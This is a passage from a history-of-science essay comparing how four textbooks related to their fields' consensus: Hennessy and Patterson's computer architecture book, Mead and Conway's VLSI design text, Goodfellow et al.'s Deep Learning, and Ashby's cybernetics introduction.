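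It did not introduce measurement to the industry, however. Several manufacturers had set up a group called SPEC in 1988 to agree on standard test programs. With this as the date of agreement,

lag on methods = 1990 − 1988 = +2 years.

Companies would have kept comparing machines this way even without Hennessy and Patterson. Their book taught students and engineers the reasoning behind the comparisons, which they might otherwise have learned piecemeal at work.

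### How x86 survived

RISC's victory was incomplete. Intel could not replace x86, the instruction set of its personal computer processors, because customers owned too much software that depended on it. Patterson (2013), in *RISC versus CISC Wars in the PrePC and PC Eras*, explains that Intel instead built hardware that translates the simple x86 instructions, which are also the most common, into even simpler internal ones. The processor could then use techniques RISC designers had developed, such as pipelining, in which it starts one instruction before finishing the previous one.

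The translation took extra hardware, and Intel still needed microcode for the complicated instructions. Patterson calls this the "CISC tax". But Intel's factories could make smaller transistors than its RISC competitors could use, and as chips grew, the translation hardware took up a smaller share of each chip. Translation and pipelining reduced the cycles per instruction in Hennessy and Patterson's equation, and better factories helped reduce the cycle time.

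In 1995 Bhandarkar compared Intel's Pentium Pro with the Alpha 21164, a RISC processor that Digital developed to succeed the VAX. The Pentium Pro reached 80 to 90 percent of the Alpha's performance on general programs, although the Alpha was more than twice as fast on programs with heavy numerical work. For most users, the large gap of 1991 had become small. *Fundamentals of Computer Design*, the opening chapter of a later edition of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, accepts that the transistor overhead of interpreting x86 became negligible.

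Patterson counts x86 as a CISC that adopted RISC ideas, but a defender of complex instruction sets could reply that customers never had to stop using them. The question has also become less important. Bernard Cole's *RISC vs CISC* (2015) reports a comparison of x86 with two RISC families, ARM and MIPS, that found a processor's internal design mattered more than its instruction set. Still, RISC processors run nearly all smartphones, where price and battery life matter most.

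Hennessy and Patterson's way of comparing machines lasted better than the argument for RISC. They received the 2017 Turing Award for "a systematic, quantitative approach" to designing and evaluating computers, according to the listing for *Computer Architecture* at the bookseller Abbey's. The textbook's sixth edition added a chapter on processors built for one kind of task, such as running neural networks, which raise quite different questions from the VAX. A shared way of measuring can outlast the position it was meant to support because opponents can use it too, as Intel's supporters could once the Pentium Pro had nearly caught up. Abelson and Sussman's critics had no agreed measure of how well a student understands programs, so they argued from their own classroom experience.

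## Creating a chip design method and its community, 1980

*Introduction to VLSI Systems*, by Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Lynn Conway of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), taught a chip design method that very few people had tried. VLSI, or very-large-scale integration, means putting a very large number of transistors on one chip. Hennessy and Patterson, by contrast, published their textbook when designers had nearly settled the dispute over instruction sets. Mead and Conway wrote for people who designed computers but had never designed a chip. Their book's copyright date is 1980, but students were already using it in autumn 1979.

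### Each factory's own rules

A chip has several layers, each with its own pattern of lines. A factory can print lines only so thin and so close together, and in the 1970s its engineers wrote these limits down as layout rules. Conway (2012) recalls in *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* that each new manufacturing process had its own book of rules, often 40 pages or longer. Some rules saved only tiny amounts of space, and designers drew lines at odd angles to take advantage of them. A layout that followed one factory's rules was of little use elsewhere.

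Mead recalled that chip companies kept their rules secret "although they were all pretty much the same" (quoted in Kuan and West, *Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence*, 2020). Kuan and West argue that this secrecy helped keep design and manufacturing inside the same firms.

Chips were also becoming too complicated to design by hand. In 1976 Mead, Ivan Sutherland and Tom Everhart warned the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, that nobody had a method for handling the complexity. Sutherland ran Caltech's computer science department, and his brother Bert managed a laboratory at PARC. The brothers set up a joint project, which is how Mead came to work with Conway.

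Before the book appeared, physicists already had good reasons to expect that transistors would still work when they were much smaller, and Intel's engineers already had efficient circuits. Conway recalls that most of what she and Mead needed was "all around us" and that the hard part was deciding what to leave out. But designers outside chip companies had no agreed method.

### Widths in multiples of λ

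The book taught readers to design a type of chip called nMOS, which has three layers of wiring made of metal, polysilicon and diffusion (treated paths in the silicon itself). A transistor forms wherever a polysilicon line crosses a diffusion line, so designers could sketch a circuit with coloured pencils, using blue for metal, red for polysilicon and green for diffusion. They then needed layout rules to give the lines real widths.

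Conway looked for the smallest possible set. She took all the minimum widths, gaps and overlaps that a factory required and found the largest. If every feature is at least that big, the factory can print the whole layout. She called half of this length λ. Suppose that a factory can print polysilicon lines 5 micrometres wide but must keep diffusion lines 6 micrometres apart, and that none of its other minimums is larger. Then

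λ = 6/2 = 3 micrometres.

Under the first version of the rules, polysilicon lines would be 6 micrometres wide, one more than the factory needed. Accepting the extra width kept the rules to a single page. The refined version took two pages and set widths of 3λ for metal lines and 2λ for polysilicon and diffusion lines.

Because the rules are multiples of λ, designers can use the same layout for a finer process by changing one number. The factory that made chips for Conway's students used λ = 3 micrometres in 1978 and λ = 2.5 micrometres in 1979:

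| Line | Rule | Width at λ = 3 | Width at λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 2λ | 6 micrometres | 5 micrometres |
| Metal | 3λ | 9 micrometres | 7.5 micrometres |

Every length shrinks in the same proportion, so the same circuit takes up

(2.5/3)² = 0.69

of its former area. Designers could also keep a library of tested parts and reuse them for years.

The drawback was wasted space. Conway thought this mattered little when the number of transistors that fit in a given area was doubling about every two years. At that rate, the number grows by about 41 percent a year, so a layout that takes up 41 percent more space than necessary loses about a year of progress. The waste is worthwhile if it lets the designer finish more than a year sooner. This argument is good for prototypes but weaker for a chip that a company will sell by the million, because the extra area costs money on every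 copy.

### Making a new method look established

By mid-1977 Mead and Conway had a method that almost nobody used. Conway doubted that a series of journal papers would change this, since the method contradicted so much established practice. In June she suggested writing a book and printing it on PARC's own laser printers. She reasoned that if it were comprehensive, well written and full of good examples, it "would appear to reflect years of mature practice", and readers would take it seriously.

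Conway applied the same reasoning to the title page. She describes herself as the book's principal author, but she and Mead put his name first to make the book more credible, because he was a well-connected professor and she was almost unknown outside their group. IBM had fired her in 1968 when she told the company about her gender transition. She had since rebuilt her career under a new identity and feared someone would expose her past.

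Conway was counting on readers to mistake the book's finished look for a sign that the method was mature. Students at Caltech and Berkeley received the first three chapters in autumn 1977, before anyone had finished the chip that was to supply the main design examples. An earlier version had failed. Dave Johannsen, a Caltech student, completed a new one that worked in December, and Conway added it to the next draft.

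Conway gave a different account much closer to the events, in a lecture from January 1981 printed as *The MPC Adventures* (1982). *The MPC Adventures* presents the drafts as part of an experiment. She observed that textbooks normally appear only after industry has widely adopted a method. In industry, a manager who tried something new on a large scale would be accused of using unsound methods, but universities could take the risk. Their students would find the errors, and if enough people used the method, it would stop seeming unsound.

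The lecture does not mention making the method look mature, but the two accounts are compatible. A polished draft could persuade teachers to try the method, and their courses would then test it. But Conway used "sound" partly to mean that the average designer feels comfortable with a method, and designers can be comfortable with a bad one, so her plan needed some evidence that didn't depend on how people felt about the book.

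### From draft chapters to working chips

That evidence came from students, who designed chips as part of the course.

| Term | Version of the book | Where it was taught | Student and research projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1977 | Chapters 1–3 | Caltech, Berkeley | No shared run |
| Spring 1978 | Chapters 1–5 | Carnegie Mellon, Washington University | No shared run |
| Autumn 1978 | Full draft | MIT | 19 |
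| Autumn 1979 | Published book | 12 universities | 82 |

Conway taught the MIT course herself. She lectured for seven weeks, then gave the students seven more to design their projects. On 6 December 1978 she sent their files to PARC over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Her colleagues there combined the 19 projects into one pattern to share the cost of manufacturing, and a Hewlett-Packard laboratory made the chips. The students had their chips by late January.

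Jim Cherry's chip, which mirrored and rotated images, worked completely. Guy Steele's chip, an entire processor for the programming language Lisp, failed only because of three small wiring errors. Conway said in her lecture that the projects had exposed constraints the method had not specified and topics the text had left out, and she still had time to correct the book before publication.

PARC promised to make chips for every university that ran the course in autumn 1979. Twelve accepted, and 124 designers submitted 82 projects. (Kuan and West instead give 124 designs from 11 universities.) PARC sent back packaged chips 29 days after the deadline, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per project. A prototype normally cost $15,000 to $20,000 and took three or four months. One project was Jim Clark's graphics processor, which became the basis for his company, Silicon Graphics.

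Universities then took up the course quickly. According to Conway's lecture, about 12 offered it in 1979–80 and more than 80 the following year. *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1982), VLSI Technology, Inc.'s notes for a videotaped course, gives the number as over 100.

### What the textbook contributed

The textbook collected the method, with a single set of rules and worked designs that others could copy. But Conway writes that her instructor's guide, rather than the textbook alone, was the first full explanation of the method. The guide contained hundreds of pages of her MIT lecture notes, with homework. In the summer of 1979, PARC also trained teachers, who took the guide home to use as a script. Without it, the course might have required Mead or Conway to be present.

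The fabrication service by itself created agreement on a file format for chip layouts. Chip companies used proprietary formats, so Ivan Sutherland and others at Caltech had devised an open one, the Caltech Intermediate Form. The book described it, but Conway said everybody used it because PARC offered to make chips from files in that format. Kuan and West report that it remained in use for three decades. A file format is fairly arbitrary, so this is good evidence that the agreement came from Mead and Conway's project, though more from the offer of chips than from the book.

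The ARPANET let teachers report a problem in the middle of a term and get an answer before their students finished. Software also spread over the network. Clark Baker, a student at MIT, wrote a program that worked out what circuit a layout would produce, and other universities soon used it to catch mistakes before manufacturing.

Conway says the MIT course convinced two DARPA managers, Robert Kahn and Duane Adams, that the method was sound, and that the book and the 1979 chips removed any remaining doubt. In 1980 the agency began a research programme that spent tens of millions of dollars. It also paid for MOSIS, a permanent version of PARC's fabrication service, which opened at the University of Southern California in 1981. Kuan and West point out that the military had its own reasons to separate design from manufacturing, since it did not want to depend on a few large suppliers. DARPA might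 well have paid for something similar without the textbook.

Chris Clare's earlier book, *Designing Logic Systems Using State Machines* (1973), also taught an unconventional way to design digital circuits, but it had much less help. House (2012) recalls in *A Paradigm Shift Was Happening All Around Us* that it spread quickly through Hewlett-Packard, where he and Clare worked. Stanford cancelled Clare's course in 1974 because it was "a little bit too unconventional". The comparison is rough because Clare's subject was different, but his book persuaded colleagues who could try the method at work and failed to persuade a university department. At universities, Mead and Conway's students had free chips to show for their work.

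### Who deserves the credit

Conway's memoir is the fullest account of these events, but she had reason to stress her own part because she had been overlooked for years. In it she says she invented the λ rules by herself and remembers Mead's jaw dropping when she showed him. In a 1981 talk at Caltech, she had described the method as joint work that grew out of Mead's courses, though she may have wanted to be generous there.

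Other accounts begin with Mead. Caltech, where he spent his career, traces the book to a class there. Good Science Project's *MOSIS the 1980s DARPA Silicon Broker* says that Mead's course first proved that what became MOSIS was useful, and treats the MIT course as modelled on his. Mead credited Ivan Sutherland with the idea for the service.

The evidence for Conway's role is strongest on how the method spread. By her account, Mead told her "Don't do it" when she proposed the 1979 run, because he feared that DARPA would take the credit and thought each university should make its own arrangements with a factory. James Gibbons of Stanford, who had no obvious stake in the question, told House that Conway was "the singular force" behind the development of chip-making services for outside designers. Mead's courses supplied much of the method, but it would probably have spread more slowly if every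 university had had to find its own factory.

### Experts who thought the method too crude

Specialists objected almost from the start. Researchers in another PARC laboratory dismissed the early work as toy designs made with toy tools. Conway recalls that experts in each part of chip design thought the treatment of their own speciality was far too simple to work. Before the 1979 run, a senior academic told PARC's director that Conway was "crazy" and that the project would embarrass Xerox, but the director let it go ahead.

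Some of the criticism was reasonable. In *Witnessing the Birth of VLSI Design*, Séquin (2012) writes that when he and others had a computer draw the layout for a small block of logic, it took more space than an expert's drawing. Many engineers in Silicon Valley called such work "toy examples". Mead made things worse by claiming that a better arrangement of the whole system would pack circuits ten or a hundred times more densely. Séquin taught from the drafts and worked with Conway as a consultant, so his concession that the early layouts could not compete is fairly strong evidence.

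A single working chip was enough to refute the objection that rules this simple could not produce one, and MIT students had designed one before most universities decided to teach the course. But working chips did not show that the method was as good as an expert's. Conway told her 1981 audience that "many" of the 1979 chips worked as planned but gave no count, and nobody had asked experts to design the same circuits for comparison.

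According to Séquin, the experts lost this second argument because circuits kept growing. Some blocks of logic soon had dozens of inputs and about a hundred outputs, and only computers could still lay them out. Mead had predicted this, but it would have happened even if he and Conway had not written a book.

It is also hard to tell how many universities adopted the course because the chips had convinced them that the method was good, rather than because they wanted chips made. A department that adopted the course got nearly free manufacturing and a better chance of DARPA funding. The 1981 figure of more than 80 universities is therefore good evidence that the method could be taught, but weaker evidence that their professors thought it was the best one. The figure also cannot show when consensus formed, because these universities were teaching from the textbook.

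### Slower agreement in industry

Companies had less to gain from free student chips, so their behaviour is a better test. Hewlett-Packard and Digital were running their own courses by 1981. The University of Washington's *Silicon Chips in the Northwest* describes a consortium with Boeing and four other companies that opened in January 1982 and taught the method to working engineers.

Few companies reorganised their business around it. Hewlett-Packard stopped making chips for universities when too many asked. House thinks it took nearly another decade for industrial designers to get the tools and factories that students had in 1979. Conway's memoir cites a 1982 magazine list of 38 companies that offered to manufacture other people's designs. Kuan and West explain that this was mostly a sideline for chip makers to fill spare capacity, which could disappear when their own orders picked up.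 Mead complained that Silicon Valley was not interested in going further.

He found a better audience in Taiwan, which he visited in the winter of 1981–82. In 1987 Morris Chang founded TSMC, the first company to do nothing but manufacture chips that others had designed. Chang credited Mead's writing, though he pointed out that Mead had never actually proposed a company of this kind. If we take 1987 as the date when industry began to accept the separation of design from manufacturing, then

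lag on methods = 1979 − 1987 = −8 years.

Of the textbooks that appeared before their fields agreed on methods, this one has the best claim to have helped create the agreement, because Chang named Mead's ideas as a source. He also saw that many designers wanted to start companies but could not afford a factory, a commercial reason that owed little to the book.

Some of what the book taught was soon out of date. Edwards (2013), in *DATE*, reports on a panel of chip designers who looked back at it. Antun Domic of Synopsys, a design software company, said that the emphasis on nMOS was a mistake, since a rival technology called CMOS was much closer than anyone had thought. MOSIS could offer CMOS by 1983. Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli of Berkeley said that early silicon compilers, programs meant to turn a description of a chip directly into a layout, lacked methods for optimising the result,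 so they produced large chips that were hard to debug.

The panel thought the separation of design from manufacturing had lasted much better. By 2013, however, transistors were so small that quirks of manufacturing were affecting designs again. Hugo De Man, a former head of the Belgian research centre IMEC, called this problem "physics hell".

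## Textbooks overtaken by change in deep learning

Mead and Conway taught nMOS shortly before chip makers moved to CMOS, but most of their method carried over. More of the material in Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's *Deep Learning* (2016) became outdated. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. *New Deep Learning Book Finished, Finalized Online Version Available* (KDnuggets, 2016) reported that the three had finished the text by April 2016, after two and a half years of work, and predicted that it would become the field's seminal book. MIT Press published it that November. The book was out of date on language seven months later, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, in June 2017.

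### Turnover without refutation

Turnover is the rate at which people stop using the methods a textbook teaches. It differs from refutation because researchers can abandon a method that the textbook describes correctly. By contrast, experiments refuted Watson's claim that RNA never serves as a template for DNA.

The Boltzmann machine, which has a long section in the 2016 book, is a good example. It is a network of units that are either on or off, and it assigns a probability to every possible pattern x of those units. Each pattern has an energy E(x), and patterns with lower energy are more likely:

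P(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z.

Z, the partition function, is the sum of e^(−E(x)) over all patterns, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that a machine has two units, and that the energy is −2 if both are on and 0 otherwise. Then

Z = 1 + 1 + 1 + e² = 10.4

P(both on) = 7.4/10.4 = 0.71.

Calculating the normalizing constant Z requires adding up a term for every possible pattern. This is easy with four patterns, but a picture of 28 by 28 black or white pixels has 2^784, or about 10^236, which is too many to add up. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote a whole chapter on ways around this problem. All of it is still true, but most people who generate images now use models that avoid the sum.

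Some methods had mostly gone out of use before the book appeared. In the chapter *Deep Generative Models*, Goodfellow and colleagues explain deep belief networks, stacks of simplified Boltzmann machines. They credit these networks with starting the revival of deep learning in 2006 but write that they were by then "rarely used".

A method can also lose its users without performing worse than its replacement. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), transformers and the older convolutional networks do about equally well on images when researchers match their computing power, data and training recipe.

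### Sorting the chapters of the 2016 book

Two later textbooks allow an estimate of the turnover. *Deep Learning* (Bishop and Bishop, 2024) has the same title as the 2016 book and was published in November 2023, despite its copyright date. *Understanding Deep Learning* (Prince, 2023) followed about five weeks later, and Prince called it the "spiritual successor" to the 2016 book. The two are not completely independent, since Prince thanks Christopher Bishop for his help.

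The sorting rule uses only the printed contents pages. Leaving out the introduction, the 2016 book has 19 chapters, and each one goes into the first category that fits:

- **Foundation:** both later books give the subject a chapter or appendix of its own.
- **Optional:** only one of them does.
- **Superseded:** neither does, but both have a chapter on a different method for the same job.
- **Absorbed:** both cover the subject in sections of other chapters.
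- **Dropped:** anything else.

| Category | Chapters of the 2016 book | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Linear algebra; probability and information theory; machine learning basics; feedforward networks; regularisation; optimisation; convolutional networks | 314 |
| Optional | Linear factor models; autoencoders; structured probabilistic models; Monte Carlo methods | 86 |
| Superseded | Recurrent and recursive networks; deep generative models | 112 |
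| Absorbed | Numerical computation; practical methodology; applications; approximate inference | 106 |
| Dropped | Representation learning; the partition function | 58 |

Prince therefore has a chapter or appendix for 7 of the 19 subjects, or 37 percent, and Bishop and Bishop have one for 11, or 58 percent. Prince has all of his seven in common with Bishop and Bishop. If we count the superseded and dropped chapters as turnover, then

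turnover = (112 + 58)/676 = 25 percent of pages in seven years,

or between 3 and 4 percent a year.

The classification of two chapters is debatable. Half of the chapter on deep generative models covers Boltzmann machines and their relatives, which neither later book lists in its contents. But the chapter also introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fakes that another cannot detect, and both later books have a chapter on these. The chapter on autoencoders, which compress data and then reconstruct it, counts as optional because Prince has a chapter only on the variational kind, which he teaches as a way of generating new data. If both chapters counted as foundations, the overlap between all three books would rise to 9 of 19, or 47 percent.

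The seven foundation chapters all come from the first two parts of the 2016 book, on mathematical background and "modern practices". Goodfellow and colleagues called the third part "Deep Learning Research", and none of its eight chapters has a counterpart in both later books. So they had already distinguished the core of the field from its frontier, and they were roughly right. The first two parts are still mostly current, except for the chapter on recurrent networks.

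Recurrent networks read a sentence one word at a time and keep a memory of earlier words, while a transformer lets every word use information directly from the others. Bishop and Bishop give recurrent networks only two short subsections in their chapter on transformers, and Prince leaves them out. In an interview with RBC Borealis, his former employer, Prince said he doubted that recurrent networks would still matter by the time his book had the most readers.

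In the same interview, however, he said he had left out energy models, the family that includes Boltzmann machines, because they need a lot of extra mathematics. The audit therefore measures what authors choose to teach, which depends on how difficult a topic is as well as how much it is used. This matters most for the partition function, since authors are likely to cut a hard topic with few current applications.

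### Abandoned methods that came back

Part of the chapter on the partition function has already returned. Taking logarithms of the formula for a Boltzmann machine gives

log P(x) = −E(x) − log Z.

The normalizing constant Z is the same for every x, so if x can vary smoothly, as the brightness of a pixel can, the slope of log P(x) with respect to x doesn't depend on Z. A model can therefore learn which changes make a picture more probable without calculating Z. This method is called score matching. Goodfellow and colleagues gave it a few pages in the middle of a chapter that few people now need. Bishop and Bishop teach it in their chapter on diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step.

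In *Representation Learning*, Goodfellow and colleagues describe a version of unsupervised pretraining in which a programmer trains a network one layer at a time on unlabelled data, then trains the whole network on a smaller set of labelled examples. They reported that researchers had "largely abandoned" unsupervised pretraining except for language. Its use for language later proved more important than its decline elsewhere, because large language models learn first from enormous amounts of unlabelled text.

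In *Unsupervised and Transfer Learning*, a chapter from an earlier draft, the three wrote that learning representations without labels would probably be a key part of future advances. They were right about the goal, but the layer-by-layer procedure did not return. The sorting rule therefore correctly counts the procedure as dropped, but it misleadingly counts the idea of learning without labels as dropped too.

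### What authors do about turnover

One response is to teach what seems likely to last. Bishop and Bishop say in their preface that they avoided surveying the latest research and concentrated on ideas "likely to stand the test of time". They point out that the transformer had stayed largely unchanged for five years while language models developed very quickly.

Mathematics is a fairly safe choice for a textbook, since both later books still cover the linear algebra and probability that had chapters in the 2016 book. But even a mathematically sound topic can be mostly dropped. Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook covered Bayesian methods, which represent uncertainty about a model's parameters with probabilities, in some depth. His new one is almost entirely non-Bayesian.

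Beginners may also not want to read through pages of background mathematics. Goodfellow and colleagues reach their chapter on feedforward networks, the basic kind, on page 163. Prince starts on neural networks on page 25, explains as much of the mathematics as he can when it comes up, and leaves only the larger topics to appendices. He also leaves earlier versions of a technique out of the main text if they are no longer useful, and puts the history in notes at the end of each chapter. He told RBC Borealis that most of his regrets about an earlier textbook were over things he had included.

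A second response is the living textbook, which its authors keep online and revise continuously instead of issuing numbered editions. *Dive into Deep Learning*, by Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, teaches with code that readers can run. The printed version has installation instructions before the first chapter, and these will probably go out of date first. Dan Jurafsky and James Martin have kept the third edition of *Speech and Language Processing* online for years as a draft they continue to revise. Several AI safety textbooks are also online.

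A textbook can be online without being revised to keep up with its field. Goodfellow and colleagues let anyone read theirs free, but they declared the online version complete in 2016. Prince calls his book "a constant work in progress" and has continued to update its files, most recently in January 2026. Yet the August 2024 revision has the same 21 chapters as the printed book, and the only visible change to the table of contents is one section heading. A release from June 2025 still runs from chapter 1 to chapter 21. Correcting mistakes continuously is much easier than reconsidering what the book should cover, and Prince is leaving additions for a second edition. That edition will probably need more on reinforcement learning, which companies now use to train language models. Prince currently covers it in a single chapter, which he calls "necessarily superficial".

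Living textbooks may also do less to create consensus. If the chapters change every year, students who used the same book a few years apart may have fewer terms and problems in common.

The third response is to write about one technique. Sutton and Barto kept to reinforcement learning and went twenty years between editions. In 2023, Prince still recommended a 2006 book on Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves, as the place to learn about them. Writing about one technique is riskier, though, because researchers can abandon the book's whole subject. A general textbook can still be useful without its chapter on Boltzmann machines, but a book only about them would have lost most of its readers.

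### What practitioners agreed on in 2016

Prince's earlier textbook helps to date the agreement on methods. He published it in June 2012 to steer computer vision towards probabilistic models. Later that year came the paper on AlexNet, a deep convolutional network for recognising images, which he says "steered the field in a completely different direction". If we take 2012 as the earliest date when computer vision agreed on deep networks, then

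lag on methods = 2016 − 2012 = +4 years at most.

Researchers also agreed on how to compare methods. Simon and colleagues attribute much of the decade's rapid progress to shared benchmarks, standard tasks that anyone can use to test a network. Goodfellow and colleagues could refer to results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, without defending their choice of benchmarks.

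Goodfellow and colleagues had much less to say about why the methods worked. When pretraining became popular, researchers thought it helped a network avoid poor local minima, which are parameter settings that no small change can improve even though better settings exist elsewhere. By 2016, researchers no longer considered local minima a serious problem, so they needed another explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that pretraining might start the network in a region of parameter settings it could not otherwise reach, but they acknowledged that this was poorly understood.

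One 2015 study of networks that predict the activity of chemicals found that pretraining was slightly harmful on average but significantly helpful for many tasks. Without a theory of pretraining, people often had to try it on their own task to find out whether it helped.

Seven years later, Prince wrote in his preface that his title was "partly a joke", because nobody really understood deep learning. In his penultimate chapter he asks why it works at all. Networks usually work on new data, even though they often have more parameters than training examples and might be expected just to memorise those examples.

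### The state of the theory in 2026

Simon and colleagues are optimistic that a theory is coming, but they describe the present much as Prince does. They write that no unified framework yet explains why networks perform so well, that theory plays little part in daily practice, and that training large models "remains more alchemy than science". As evidence of progress, they point to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limits such as infinitely wide networks, simple laws that describe performance, a better understanding of training settings, and patterns that recur across very different systems.

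The work on training settings has been the most useful in practice. The learning rate determines how far each training step changes the network, and the best value usually falls as the network gets wider. Finding it by trial and error on a very large network is expensive. Theorists write the rate as

η = η₀ × width^c

and work out which exponent c allows a very wide network to keep learning new features. Suppose that c is −1 for some layer and that the best rate for a small network is 0.008. A network 16 times as wide should then use

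0.008/16 = 0.0005.

Engineers can therefore tune a small network, which takes less computing power, and use the result to calculate the setting for a large one. Experiments with transformers of different widths support this. But the theory applies only as the width approaches infinity, and it doesn't fully explain why the calculation works so well for the much narrower networks that people train.

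Simon and colleagues are arguing for their own research programme, so their admissions about what is missing are stronger evidence than their forecast. Nobody can yet say when the field will agree on explanations. For the 2016 textbook, the lag on this part of the results is already about −10 years, and the gap is still widening.

A field can therefore have fairly mature methods but immature explanations. Newcomers to deep learning can build on the seven foundation chapters without debating them again, and researchers agree on how to measure whether a network works. Simon and colleagues point out that engineers built steam engines before physicists developed thermodynamics. But immature explanations make it harder to write a textbook that lasts, because an author has to judge whether people will keep using a method mostly from its past success. Bishop and Bishop had five years of success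 with the transformer to judge from. In 2016, Goodfellow and colleagues could have made a stronger case for the leading type of recurrent network, because it dated from 1997.

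## A textbook without lasting departments in cybernetics

Most of the main cybernetics textbook, published in 1956, is still correct, but the few American universities that set up programmes in the subject usually closed them when the founders retired or died. Deep learning, by contrast, kept growing even though parts of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook soon went out of date.

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures how far it is from its target and uses the difference to correct itself. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. They knew that a ship's steering engine with too much feedback overshoots, corrects too far the other way and can swing wildly. They asked the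 physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients overshot in the same way when reaching for a pencil. Rosenblueth answered that doctors knew the condition well, called it purpose tremor and often saw it in patients with injuries to the cerebellum, a part of the brain.

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) complained that people working in the field had no common terminology and no name for it. His group coined the name in 1947 from the Greek word for steersman. From 1946 to 1953, the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation held conferences in New York on "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems". According to Umpleby (2008), in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, the physicist Heinz von Foerster suggested putting "Cybernetics" at the front of that title after Wiener's book appeared. People soon called the meetings the Macy Conferences on Cybernetics.

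Wiener's book named the field but was not a textbook. In the preface to the 1961 edition, he called it "an intensely personal book" and said he had never meant to cover everything that others had done.

### Ashby's exercises and the law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist Ross Ashby wrote *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as a textbook for physiologists, psychologists and sociologists who thought they would have to study electronics and advanced mathematics first. He used only elementary algebra and supplied many graded exercises, with answers at the back. In one exercise, a butler has whisky, gin and sherry and does not know which of three guests is coming. The first drinks only sherry or wine, the second only gin or brandy, and the third only red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler can satisfy whoever comes by serving gin to the second guest and sherry to either of the others.

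The exercise prepares readers for the law of requisite variety, which limits how well any regulator can do. Ashby presented the law as a game played on a grid, where each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell is the resulting outcome. The regulator sees the row before choosing a column. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always made the same response would get a different outcome for every disturbance.

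Suppose that there are 12 disturbances and 3 responses. Any one outcome can appear at most once in each column, so it can cover at most three of the twelve rows. The regulator therefore has to accept at least

12/3 = 4 kinds of outcome.

Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. In bits,

log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 3.58 − 1.58 = 2,

and two bits are enough to distinguish four outcomes. This form let him connect the law to Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a correction channel can remove only as much noise as it can carry information.

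Suppose the weather would warm a greenhouse to between 1 and 12 whole degrees above its target, and a cooler can remove 0, 1 or 2 degrees. The cooler can turn a rise of 1, 2 or 3 degrees into a rise of 1, a rise of 4, 5 or 6 into a rise of 4, and so on, leaving four possible outcomes of 1, 4, 7 and 10. A cooler that removes 0, 4 or 8 degrees can limit the outcomes to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Four is the fewest outcomes the law allows with three cooling settings, so both coolers reach the limit, but the second keeps the greenhouse closer to its target. The law sets a minimum number of outcomes, but it doesn't help anyone choose good responses.

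Ashby also covered the case where some disturbances have the same effect even if the regulator does nothing. If each outcome appears up to twice in a column, the minimum falls to

12/(3 × 2) = 2.

The law is a theorem about tables and, as Ashby pointed out, it "owes nothing to experiment". Researchers could hardly dispute the theorem itself, but they could disagree about how to apply it. Ashby's own example was Hitler, whose control over Germany he put at "just 1 man-power", though he added that this remained to be tested. A critic could object that a dictator acts through thousands of officials. The theorem does not specify whether those officials belong to the regulator or to the country being regulated, so whoever applies it has to decide.

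If we take the last Macy conference as the latest date of agreement on the name, then

lag on the name = 1956 − 1953 = +3 years at least.

There is no date for agreement on problems or methods. Umpleby writes that cyberneticians never agreed on fundamentals.

### Why the American programmes closed

Umpleby's main explanation is that people stayed in their home disciplines. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, who had attended the Macy conferences, said in 1968 that they had hoped to do interdisciplinary research in a shared language, but "the whole thing fragmented". Umpleby traces roughly four traditions from the original group:

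| Founders | Where their cybernetics went |
|---|---|
| Alan Turing and John von Neumann | Computer science, artificial intelligence and robotics |
| Norbert Wiener | Electrical engineering |
| Warren McCulloch | Second-order cybernetics, the study of how observers work |
| Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead | Anthropology, psychology and family therapy |

Ashby's textbook suited a field without lasting departments. He wrote for specialists who wanted to apply cybernetics to "their own speciality", and a physiologist who finished the book's exercises could go back to physiology. Mead and Conway's chip design textbook, by contrast, came with a course, trained teachers and a manufacturing service that universities had to join as institutions.

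A second explanation is that the word "cybernetics" came to mean too much. Ronald Kline argues in *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) that cybernetics was at once a field, a worldview, a buzzword, a fad and a theory of automation, according to the review *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* in Issues in Science and Technology. Another review, *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, summarises his chronology as a craze in the 1950s and a decline in the 1960s. By the end, "information" was becoming the fashionable word. The definitions that Umpleby collected support Kline, ranging from a general theory of regulation to "the art of constructing defensible metaphors". But vagueness alone cannot make a field fail, because computer scientists never agreed on what their subject was either, and they had departments.

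The third explanation is competition from artificial intelligence. People who wanted to understand the brain and people who wanted to build useful programs split at a conference at Dartmouth in 1956, the year of Ashby's textbook, and had little to do with each other afterwards. Funders plausibly favored the program builders because they had machines to show. Umpleby gives no budgets for either group, so the evidence for a shift in funding is weaker than the evidence for when the groups split.

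Von Foerster founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958, which was the leading American centre for cybernetics in the 1960s. Ashby moved from England to Illinois after a conference there in 1961. The university then had the author of the textbook, a well-known laboratory and a supply of doctoral students. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment during the unrest over the Vietnam War, and in the early 1970s it cut off military money for research without a military purpose, including the laboratory's. Von Foerster retired in 1976, and the laboratory closed.

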